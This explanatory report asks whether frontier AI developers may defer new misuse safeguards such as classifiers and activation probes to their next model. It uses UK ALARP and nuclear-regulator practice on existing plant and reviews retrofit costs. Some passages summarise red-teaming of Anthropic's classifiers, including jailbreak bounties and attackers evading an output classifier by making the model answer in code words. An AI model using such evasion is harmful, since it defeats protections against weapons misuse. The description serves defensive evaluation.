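# Whether frontier AI developers may defer new safeguards to their next model generation

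## The question and the test behind it

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, usually offer several at once, and safeguards against misuse keep improving after a model is released. For each improvement, a developer has to choose whether to add it to its current models or only to the next one. Suppose a developer has just finished a better misuse classifier, a smaller program that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks exchanges that seem to seek help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer still offers three older versions of its model and plans to release a new one in two months. It can add the classifier to all four, or it can defer, which means adding the classifier only to the new model and leaving the other three unchanged until it withdraws them.

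British safety regulators face a similar choice with industrial plant, and they sometimes let an existing installation keep to a lower standard than a new one. The test they apply predates modern computing and needs some adapting before it can be used for AI.

### Models, versions and safeguards

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model produces useful text or code. A model version, or snapshot, is one fixed set of weights offered under its own name or date.

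A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. People use it through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive its answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A developer can put a new classifier in front of its hosted models at any time, but it can't do this for copies on other people's machines. The three older versions in the example are all hosted.

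Some safeguards operate outside the model's weights, such as classifiers on inputs and outputs, checks on account holders, monitoring, and the routing of risky requests to a different model. Others are part of the model itself, because the developer trained it to refuse certain requests or filtered dangerous material out of its training data. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary developer that uses both. It trains its model on human feedback to be harmless and has a separate AI assistant monitor use and flag suspected violations to a member of staff. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates measures at the level of data and model from those at the level of the surrounding system.

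Here, "next generation" means the first version whose weights the developer settles after the new safeguard becomes available. That version may be a minor update, which is an existing model trained a little further and given a new date, or a newly pretrained model built from scratch. The difference matters for safeguards in the model, because a minor update can include new refusal training, but better filtering of the original training data has to wait for a newly pretrained model, which may take much longer. A classifier requires neither, so in the example, introducing it with a new model is convenient but not technically necessary.

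Buhl and colleagues offer one way to tell a small change from a large one. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It allows in advance for a year of gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for extra training that uses more than 10% of the computing power of the original run. If improvements exceed those allowances, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

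The argument for deferral is that the three old versions will soon be gone, so adding the classifier to them would protect people only briefly. The engineers who would add it could instead work on the model most users are about to move to. Adding it also disturbs a service that customers have built products on. The argument against deferral is that the old versions can contribute to harm every day they stay in service, and anyone intent on misuse can pick the version with the weakest protection. A developer that always has a new model two months away could also defer indefinitely.

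Both sides are weighing trouble against risk, and British safety law has a rule for that weighing.

### What ALARP asks

The rule is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The duty-holder, the organisation legally responsible for controlling a risk, must keep reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the comparison with AI, the duty-holder is the developer.

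The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of an underground road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. If the owner can show a gross disproportion between them, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", it has met its duty and may decline the measure. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

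Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), bases its guidance for inspectors on those passages. ALARP differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which rules out any measure whose costs exceed its benefits. Under ALARP, the duty-holder must adopt a measure unless it can show that the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, an introduction for new staff, gives two deliberately extreme examples: spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not.

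Between those extremes the arithmetic needs one more number. Write C for the sacrifice, B for the value of the harm avoided and F for the disproportion factor, the number of times cost may exceed benefit before the disproportion counts as gross. The duty-holder may decline the measure only if

C > F × B.

Suppose, with invented figures, that fitting the classifier to one old version would cost £300,000 and avert harm worth £100,000. The work would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would require it if F were 5, because £300,000 is less than five times £100,000. HSE has no formula for F. It believes the factor should rise with the risk, but concedes that no authoritative case law settles the point.

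HSE limits what duty-holders may count as costs. They may include installation, operation, maintenance, temporary shutdowns and any productivity lost directly because of the measure, as when a new guard slows a machine. They must subtract any savings, and they may not consider their ability to pay. An AI developer could therefore count the computing power the classifier uses and perhaps the slower answers, but not a shortage of money this year. HSE also asks duty-holders to assess locations separately, because a measure that would cost too much across a whole system may still be reasonably practicable where the risk is high or the work is cheap. Similarly, the answer may differ among the three old versions of the AI model.

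Cost can also justify accepting a risk only up to a certain level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the common arrangement of two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and the ALARP test applies between the two. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per plant-year, and regulators regard a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Nobody has agreed equivalent figures for AI models.

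Most decisions do not require a computation, because inspectors compare what a duty-holder does with relevant good practice, meaning the controls that HSE recognises as normally sufficient for a given kind of risk. HSE identifies these controls through discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. A control does not qualify merely because a whole industry or a few careful firms use it, and good practice can go out of date as technology improves. Where a technology is too new to have its own good practice, HSE expects the duty-holder to follow whatever existing good practice applies and then to weigh risk against sacrifice from first principles. Frontier AI is roughly in that position. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

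This report uses ALARP only as an analogy. HSE wrote its guidance for duties under British health and safety legislation, and whether any law binds AI developers in a similar way is a separate question. By analogy, a developer that wants to defer a safeguard would have to compare the cost of the retrofit (adding the safeguard to a version already in service) with the risk that deferral would leave in place.

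### Whether the method carries over to AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists ALARP among the risk-management tools from other safety-critical industries that could apply to general-purpose AI, but warns that such practices can be difficult to translate. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) recommends ALARP for the systems the draft Act classed as high-risk, as a more reasonable standard than the European Commission's requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible".

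Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at York, apply it directly to frontier AI. They point out that a risk assessment combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty by letting a developer deploy the model where further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate. That seems too quick, because an infinite quantity on Asquith's first scale outweighs any finite sacrifice. The developer could then never decline a safeguard that made the catastrophe even slightly less likely. ALARP becomes usable only once someone has made a finite estimate of the risk, however rough, and that estimate would have to come from the context-specific risk assessment that they also call for.

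Their main complaint is about how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case. Much of the AI work, as they read it, argues that a model is safe to release because tests at the point of deployment found nothing wrong. In aerospace, engineers rest the argument on decisions made throughout development, and a flight test that ends without a crash is only one piece of the evidence. The safety case then stays alive until decommissioning. (Buhl and colleagues, whom they criticise, do mention that some industries update safety cases throughout a system's life, though briefly.)

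This dispute affects whether developers may defer safeguards. If a safety case concerns only the decision to release, the three old versions have already passed and need no further review. If it applies until a model is retired, a better classifier is a reason to reassess all three. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) reaches a similar position without relying on the British test. It treats the remaining risk from a misaligned system as acceptable only when developers have reduced and contained it as far as reasonably possible, can publicly justify what they tolerate, and keep the assessment open to revision.

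*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes the borrowing more harshly. It argues that AI laboratories have redefined the safety case and use red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, instead of established techniques such as fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. This is still an objection to how the laboratories do safety work, and an engineer could accept all of it and conclude that they should do that work properly.

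Ziosi and colleagues raise a doubt about the method itself. They include ALARP among the established ways to decide how much risk is acceptable, but observe that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are a proxy for risk and do not measure how likely or severe the harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical settings with high uncertainty and to harms that nobody can quantify. They say the suitability of such decision techniques for frontier AI is largely untested. They do not reject ALARP by name, but their doubt also applies to it, because Asquith's computation needs an amount of risk to weigh.

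*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports the same gap, finding that the thresholds in use are largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Koessler and colleagues favour explicit limits on risk, but in 2024 they thought estimates were still too unreliable to settle a decision alone, because past incidents were few, researchers poorly understood why AI systems fail, and companies and governments each held information the other lacked. OpenAI has since made a comparable admission in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

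When the numbers are missing, a common alternative is to compare models with each other. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes the comparative argument, common in safety cases for model updates, in which a developer tries to show that a system is no worse than some comparator. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. Deferral adds another problem when the comparator is the developer's own previous version. Leaving that version without the new classifier makes it easier for the successor to look safe, and the comparison doesn't show whether the old version is safe enough to keep running.

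The missing numbers matter less at the extremes. HSE accepts qualitative judgement where costs are plainly high and the gain marginal, or where a cheap change removes a significant risk. A finished classifier that costs little to switch on and closes a known route to grave harm would hardly need numerical estimates to justify it. In the middle cases HSE leans towards safety. It gives more weight to benefits as the risk rises, which it says compensates to some extent for imprecise estimates. It adds that uncertainty is generally greatest for unlikely but severe events, which fairly describes the misuse that worries frontier developers most. So a developer that cannot estimate the risk of leaving an old version alone is badly placed to defer on grounds of cost, because under *Edwards* the developer would have to show that the cost is disproportionate to the risk.

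## How UK safety practice treats existing plant

British safety law requires companies to reduce risks as low as is reasonably practicable (ALARP) at existing plants, just as at new ones. HSE explains in its principles for inspectors that the risk remaining after this can be higher at an existing plant than at a similar new one. A measure that has become good practice for every new plant may therefore not be required at an old one.

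The UK regulators' allowance for existing plant is the closest British precedent for a developer that wants to put its new classifier only on its next model. The regulators give reasons for the allowance and set limits on it, and a developer that relies on it has to accept those too.

### Why an old plant may carry more risk

HSE names four factors that could lead to a difference between existing and new plant: how practicable it is to retrofit the measure, the extra cost of retrofitting it compared with designing it in, the risks of installing it, and the existing plant's projected lifetime.

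The duty-holder must first establish whether an improvement is possible, and only then weigh its cost against the safety benefit. An old building may have no room for a second cooling system, in which case no comparison is needed. If the work is awkward but possible, the duty-holder still has to make the comparison.

Changing an existing plant costs more because the operator has to stop production and cut metal to move a pipe, while a designer only has to redraw a line. HSE also uses different starting points for existing and new plants. At an existing plant, the duty-holder starts from the present situation and counts the cost of changing it, so the argument is about how far to catch up with good practice. At a plant still under construction, nobody can separate the cost of a safety measure from the cost of building. HSE therefore starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable,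 such as existing good practice, and the argument is about whether to go further.

Installing a safety measure can itself be dangerous, and HSE wants that danger weighed against the measure's benefit once it is in place. McFadden (2020), in *Regulation of UK Nuclear Legacy Facilities*, describes how hard this can be for Britain's oldest nuclear buildings, some more than 60 years old, which still hold radioactive fuel and waste. Opening them to remove the material exposes workers and the public to an immediate risk, but leaving them shut lets the risk grow as the buildings decay, until it becomes intolerable. McFadden compares doing nothing with two ways of removing the material. The faster one lowers the long-term hazard soonest, but its short-term risk is probably intolerable, so he favours a slower one with a smaller temporary rise in risk. He adds that reluctance to accept any temporary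 rise led to inaction in the past, which made the job harder. Although emptying a building is not a retrofit, it involves the same weighing, and his account suggests that installation risk is more often a reason to find a safer method than a reason not to do the work.

A measure can also move risk from some people to others. If the hazard stays the same, as when a fan clears fumes from a workshop by blowing them over the neighbours, HSE subtracts the added risk from the benefit. If the measure creates a different hazard, the duty-holder has to control that one separately, and should drop the measure only if the new risk, properly controlled, would still exceed the old one. The first case would apply to a developer that put the classifier on one old version if misusers then moved to the other two. The retrofit would look less worthwhile than it is if the developer assessed it only on its own.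 HSE also looks at the whole system, which for the developer means costing all three versions together.

The projected remaining life of a plant limits how much good a safety measure can do. A guard fitted to a machine with two years left prevents at most two years of injuries, and it may cost as much as a guard on a machine with twenty years left.

All four factors affect the comparison of C with F × B. Retrofitting raises the cost C, while installation risk and a short remaining life reduce the benefit B. HSE does not list as a factor whether the plant met the standard in force when it was built, and the comparison has no term for it.

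HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (SPC/Permissioning/39), an internal circular for inspectors of major hazard sites, states the allowance most plainly. It said that it may not be reasonably practicable to apply a measure to an existing plant, even where a new plant would need it to reduce risks ALARP. This was to depend on the circumstances of the site, the level of risk and whether the costs were grossly disproportionate. However, the circular also told inspectors to expect new technology unless the duty-holder could demonstrate gross disproportion "unequivocally". HSE now marks the circular as withdrawn, so it should not be cited as current guidance. The allowance still stands because HSE continues to publish the general principles, which include the four factors.

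### What the allowance does not excuse

An operator cannot justify leaving a plant unchanged by its age alone. Under HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), an operator reviewing an existing plant should compare its measures with current good practice and adopt that practice so far as is reasonably practicable. When a standards body raises a code or standard, the operator should check whether the plant can meet the new version and upgrade the plant if that is reasonably practicable.

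HSE also writes that it does not normally accept less protection than current good practice would provide. This is consistent with the allowance for old plant if current good practice is the default and the duty-holder must justify any departure from it. For new plant, good practice is only the starting point, and the designer must then ask whether further measures are reasonably practicable. So deferring a measure at an old plant does not entitle an operator to leave it out of the next one.

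Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies the same test to reactors and other nuclear sites. In its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (current version issued October 2025), ONR expects operators to compare older facilities with modern standards of good practice, even if those standards did not exist when the facilities were built. If the same rule applied to AI, developers could not defend a model on the grounds that it passed all its safety tests when it was released.

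Even when an operator is justified in refusing the full measure, HSE points out that partial solutions or alternative measures may still reduce the risk. ONR expects operators to keep looking for them, including new technology as it becomes available. An operator that can justify not installing a complete new fire-protection system because of the disruption might still protect the rooms where a fire would do the most damage. Likewise, a developer that can justify not running the full classifier on an old version might run a cheaper filter on the most dangerous subjects, or restrict who can use that version.

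Where several of these substitutes pass the cost test, HSE requires the duty-holder to use the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk. It does not accept "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". A developer may therefore use a weak filter only after ruling out the stronger ones.

ONR adds that a simple measure that can be installed quickly may bring an early benefit while the operator prepares a more complete one. Deferring the full safeguard is therefore compatible with acting immediately, and a developer that only defers has skipped the interim step.

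### When the plant is about to close

Operators of ageing facilities sometimes argue that an upgrade is unreasonable because the facility will soon shut. ONR sets conditions on this argument under the heading "residual facility life". It is the closest British parallel to the argument that an old model version will be gone in a few months.

ONR expects the plant's remaining life to be short compared with the life it was designed for. It also expects careful monitoring and review for as long as the plant operates. Nuclear site licences already require periodic safety reviews, which continue even when closure is approaching. In these reviews, the operator re-examines the plant, its safety analysis and what it has learned from experience.

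The operator must then show again, using current data and standards, that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It cannot rely on the argument it made when the plant opened, or on an old cost estimate for a measure that has since become cheaper.

Risk must stay below the upper limit of tolerable risk, which ONR calls the Basic Safety Level, for the rest of the plant's life. If ONR judges the risk intolerable, it expects the operator to stop operating the facility unless there is no safer alternative. ONR notes that an operator can meet its legal duty by doing everything reasonably practicable and still run a plant whose risk is unacceptable. Similarly, an AI developer could prove that retrofitting a safeguard was grossly disproportionate and still have no case for keeping the model version in service.

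ONR may accept an argument that a plant's remaining life is too short to justify an upgrade if the end of that life is "irrevocably fixed", typically within ten years. The words "may" and "typically" leave the decision to the inspector, so an operator whose plant has nine years left has no automatic right to refuse an upgrade.

A plant's short remaining life can justify declining a safety measure only if the closure date is fixed. Suppose an operator declines a measure because its plant will close in three years, then postpones the closure twice, by three years each time. The plant will have run for nine years without the measure, although the operator never had to weigh more than three years of benefit. A measure that was too expensive for three years of protection might have been worth it for nine. A developer that keeps deferring a safeguard because its next model is two months away would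 be repeating the same calculation on a shorter cycle.

The ten-year figure applies to plant that lasts for decades. McFadden dates the construction of Britain's first-generation Magnox power reactors to between 1956 and 1971, and the last one operating, at Wylfa, ran until 2015, at least 44 years after it was built. Ten years is less than a quarter of that time. No current AI model version has existed for ten years, so only the proportion and the use of a fixed date can carry over to AI.

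### What ONR's 2026 draft would change

ONR is rewriting the broader principles that its inspectors use to judge safety cases. The consultation draft, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), keeps the allowance for plant near the end of its life but adds more explicit warnings.

In the draft, ONR treats residual life as one kind of "time at risk", a period when risk is higher than normal and the operator has to justify it. This includes facilities whose safety margins have eroded and those whose design has fallen behind modern standards. The second group is more relevant to AI, because model weights do not wear out but a model version can fall behind when better safeguards appear. A nuclear operator in that position would have to justify the gap even if its plant had not deteriorated.

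An operator may cite a definitive shutdown date as part of a "broader, balanced justification", but may not justify a risk solely by its short duration. The October 2025 guide already has a similar rule for temporary increases in risk, such as those during maintenance. In the draft, ONR extends the rule to all periods of heightened risk, including the last years of an old plant. ONR also tells inspectors to be wary of an operator that keeps extending such a period because it has failed to complete the work needed to return the risk to normal.

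The operator may not rely solely on numerical estimates, or on averaging the risk over a longer period. Averaging over a year could make a plant look acceptable despite a month of high risk. Under the draft, the operator should also monitor whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and have some way to regain control if they fail.

The draft is slightly more flexible than the October guide on the upper limit. A plant above the Basic Safety Level may continue to operate only if the operator can demonstrate that it has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further in the short term. Inspectors should then seek a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable, and otherwise consider shutting the plant or restricting what it does. ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more is stricter, at 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the limit for one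 person's risk of death from accidents. Misuse of a frontier model to cause mass casualties would resemble an accident of that size.

The draft's passage on time at risk does not repeat the ten-year figure. The omission is weak evidence that ONR has abandoned the figure, because these principles are meant to be general and inspectors find the detail in supporting guides, such as the October 2025 guide. ONR has scheduled the next review of that guide for January 2029.

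ONR (2026) proposes that inspectors should not seek further improvements where the annual radiation dose to a person off the site is below 0.1 millisieverts, up from 0.02. The operator would still have a legal duty to reduce risk, but inspectors would ask less of an old plant with very low doses.

ONR has not finalised any of this. It took comments until 18 September 2026 and aims to publish the finished principles in December, according to its *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026). It also plans to revise its risk framework after a government panel reports on how regulators interpret tolerable risk in the nuclear industry. Ministers promised that panel in March 2026 as a way to "restore proportionality in decision making", in a statement carried by Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). The government expects to complete its nuclear reforms by the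 end of 2027, subject to legislation, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

Pressure for reform extends to the gross disproportion test itself. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, recalls that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". He expects one recommendation of the taskforce behind the reforms to affect health and safety regulation well beyond the nuclear industry. If Britain softened the test, an operator could refuse more upgrades on cost, and an analogy based on the current guidance would be stricter than UK law. HSE and ONR guidance still requires the disproportion to be gross.

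### Which costs count

The allowance depends so heavily on cost that an operator free to choose its own accounting could justify almost any refusal. Both regulators therefore restrict what an operator may count as a cost.

Only the duty-holder's own costs count against a safety measure. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* excludes costs that fall on other parties, such as members of the public. ONR likewise does not let a nuclear site reject a measure because of what a separately owned neighbouring site would have to spend. Under this rule, a frontier AI developer could count its own engineering time and perhaps its own lost income, but not what its customers would spend on retesting their products. This removes much of the objection that a retrofit disturbs a service others have built on.

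The costs must also be necessary to put the measure in place. HSE allows "no gold plating or deluxe measures", so an operator can't reject a safeguard as too expensive by pricing the most luxurious version. The operator also can't count income that is only delayed. If work on an offshore platform interrupts production, the oil is still in the field afterwards, so the operator may count roughly the interest on the delayed income and any extra running costs, but not the value of the oil.

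HSE treats savings as a reduction in cost and does not add them to the safety benefit. The difference can decide a case, because the disproportion factor multiplies benefits but not savings. With S for the savings, the duty-holder may decline the measure only if

C − S > F × B.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a classifier costs £300,000 to fit, saves £50,000 in staff time on manual review and averts harm worth £45,000, and that F is 5. HSE's method subtracts the savings from the cost, so the net cost is £250,000 and the multiplied benefit is £225,000, and the developer may decline to fit the classifier. If the savings counted as a benefit instead, the developer would compare £300,000 with five times £95,000, or £475,000, and would have to fit it. HSE's method is therefore more lenient to the duty-holder in this case. A possible exception is the cost of rebuilding a plant that itself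 serves safety, such as one that treats hazardous waste. HSE may allow avoiding that cost to count as a benefit, which makes the safety measure more likely to be required.

Timing can reduce the cost further. Closing a plant solely to fit a measure may be grossly disproportionate when fitting it during planned maintenance is not. If a duty-holder rejects a measure largely because of lost production, HSE wants it to show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the balance. If a measure lengthens an outage that would have happened anyway, ONR counts only the extra cost. Similarly, a developer that already plans to update the servers running its old model versions could hardly count the whole interruption as a cost of adding the classifier.

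ONR's one qualification to the rule that ability to pay does not count is that difficulties in prioritising work, or in having the means to carry out a measure, can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" it would take. This gives some support to a developer that says its few specialists are busy with the next model. The developer would need to show what those specialists are doing and how long the retrofit would keep them from it. The argument would be weak if the developer could hire more specialists but preferred not to.

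HSE does not allow operators to use even a careful cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to depart from relevant good practice unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. ONR wants the operator's case to rest mainly on a reasoned argument about what more the operator could do and why it should not do it, with figures only in support.

### The conditions for a deferral

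Carried over to AI, these rules would let a developer leave a model version in service without a new safeguard if it meets eight conditions:

1. The developer compares the version with current good practice for new models, whatever standard applied when it released the version.
2. It shows that it cannot add the safeguard to this version, or that the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed.
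3. It counts only its own necessary costs, subtracts any savings, assumes that it will do the work at the least disruptive planned opportunity, and leaves out its ability to pay.
4. If it relies on the risk of installing the safeguard, it weighs that risk against the benefit over the version's remaining life and considers safer ways of doing the work.
5. If it relies on a short remaining life, that life is short relative to the version's whole service life, the retirement date is irrevocably fixed, and the short duration is not its only argument.
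6. The risk from the version stays below the limit of tolerable risk until retirement.
7. It adopts the partial or alternative measures that are reasonably practicable in the meantime.
8. It keeps monitoring the version, updates its case with current data and standards, and decides again if the risk rises, the retrofit becomes cheaper or the retirement date moves.

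## What it costs to add a safeguard to a released model

A developer could easily meet the cost condition for deferral if adding a safeguard meant training the model again. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 that cost was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times what it was for GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for the models it released. The cost of retraining a version with a few months left would look grossly disproportionate for almost any safeguard.

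Most safeguards against misuse need nothing of the kind. Many work on the text going into and out of the model and leave its weights alone, and others add or change a small number of weights. Their cost has a one-off part, for fitting and testing the safeguard on a particular version, and a running part that lasts as long as the version does. Write A for the one-off cost, r for the extra computing as a share of what the version already uses, M for the version's monthly computing bill and t for the months it stays in service. Then

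C = A + r × M × t.

The cost of adding a safeguard excludes the cost of inventing it, because the developer has to pay that for the next model anyway. For a version that few people use, M is low and A makes up most of the cost. The risk from such a version may not be proportionally low, since one capable misuser could cause great harm.

### Account checks and monitoring

The easiest safeguards to extend to released models are those that apply to customer accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the frontier developers' industry body, describes identity checks, access tiers that open sensitive capabilities only to approved users, and logs that let staff look back for patterns of misuse. A developer that already verifies the customers of its new model can require the same verification for its older models by changing who may use them.

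To cover another model version, the developer only has to add it to the access rules and the logs. Most of the running cost is for staff. The Frontier Model Forum notes that human review is slow and hard to scale. Logs of customers' conversations also raise privacy problems, especially when customers handle confidential material.

The Forum also describes reserving versions with weaker safeguards for verified users, such as medical researchers who need franker answers about pathogens. An old version without the new classifier also has weaker safeguards than its successor, so the same restriction would suit it. Identity checks also help classifiers, because they make it harder to hide a harmful task by splitting it across several accounts.

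### Separate classifiers

The quickest classifier to set up is a language model with a written instruction to judge whether a request or an answer is harmful. It needs no training, and the same instruction can work for every version of the model it protects. But Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using an equally capable model to check every exchange could double the cost of the service. That may be acceptable for a few weeks while the developer prepares something cheaper.

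*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper safeguard built at Anthropic. The team started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers on both kinds of subject. The team varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They then trained two smaller language models on the results. One checks the user's request. The other scores the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through.

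To cover a new kind of misuse, the developer rewrites the constitution, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, all without changing the model they guard. It does this once, and can then put the same classifiers in front of any version it hosts. For each version, it has to connect the classifiers to the servers, choose a threshold for blocking and run tests.

The 2025 classifiers increased the computing needed to serve the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic describes the rise in refusals as not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would amount to about 19 extra refusals. In an automated test, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

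Human testers also had difficulty breaking an earlier prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody had found one, although some extracted part of the information. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* does mention one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first generation. The prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later classifiers, so this test doesn't show that a developer could get as much protection while refusing as few harmless requests as the later classifiers do.

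An overhead of 23.7% gives some support to the cost argument for deferral. If computing for a released model cost £1 million a month, for example, the classifiers would add £237,000 a month. Within a year, however, Anthropic had a much cheaper design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems, all aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

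| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

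In the first design, the classifier that checked answers never saw the question. Attackers learned to get past it by making the main model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. The second design checks the question and answer together, which roughly halved the rate of serious breaches but cost 50% more to run.

The two-stage designs save money by looking hard only at suspicious exchanges. A cheap first stage screens everything and passes on whatever it flags to a more accurate second stage. Because a flag at the first stage leads to a closer look and not to a refusal, the first stage can afford many false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the arithmetic. If the first stage costs s₁ and the second s₂, both as shares of the main model's computing, and the first passes on a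 fraction f of harmless traffic, then

r = s₁ + f × s₂.

They use illustrative costs of 0.1% for a probe and 25% for a large classifier. In Anthropic's month-long trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, which would make r about 1.5%. Anthropic itself calculated roughly 1%, but for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, an older model than the one in the trial. In the hypothetical case of £1 million a month, 1% is £10,000.

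The improvement in wrongful refusals is smaller than it first appears. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. The drop is only from 0.073% to 0.050% when measured against the input and output classifiers in the table, which the team built for this comparison, and both intermediate designs refused less. The percentages also include any requests the system was right to refuse.

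The evidence on robustness is also limited. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious breach of the final system, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions. They found five in 569,000 attempts on the version that runs a small classifier first. These counts are too small to show which system is stronger. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the small-classifier version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

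For a retrofit, the ranking matters less than the fact that the classifiers were tested on different models. The input and output classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the classifier that reads both inputs and outputs guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues accepted the mismatch because earlier results suggested that the strength of such a system depends mainly on its classifiers. If they are right, much of what a developer learns by attacking a classifier on the new model also holds for the same classifier on an old one. They didn't test this directly, so the developer would still need to run some checks on each version.

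### Probes that read the model's activations

The cheapest system in the comparison relies on a probe, a small calculation on the model's activations. These are the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token, a word or piece of a word, and normally discards. In its simplest form a probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The result p estimates how likely it is that the exchange is harmful.

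To train a probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the model, records the activations and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They gave more weight in training to tokens that the probe scored as harmful, so that it could score the harmless opening of a conversation as harmless even if the conversation later turned dangerous.

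Running a probe takes almost no extra compute because the main model has already computed the activations. On Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

Developers can reuse a separate classifier across model versions, but they generally have to fit a new probe to each version, because a probe's weights depend on the model's internal arrangement, which further training can change. The Frontier Model Forum says this is often relatively quick. The labelled examples, which are the expensive part, can be reused. Sharma and colleagues point out that data generated from their constitution can also be used to train probes, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues needed only about a quarter of their dataset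 to train theirs.

In the running example, the developer would therefore run existing data through each of the three old versions, then fit the probe's weights, choose a threshold and test the system separately for each one. It would also have to give the probe access to activations inside the software that serves each version, which could take longer than fitting the weights if the old versions run on older software.

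Kramár and colleagues developed probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs in its products. Running a probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model to do the same job. Making the probes reliable on long prompts was harder. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones, where a harmful request may be a few lines within a large amount of harmless code. Training on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive.

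They then looked for probe designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The best reached a weighted error of 2.50%, close to the 2.38% of a probe trained on long prompts. The choice of design mattered far more than picking the best of 100 training runs from different random starting points. This is encouraging for retrofits, because a developer can do the design work once, for the new model, and repeat only the inexpensive training for the old ones.

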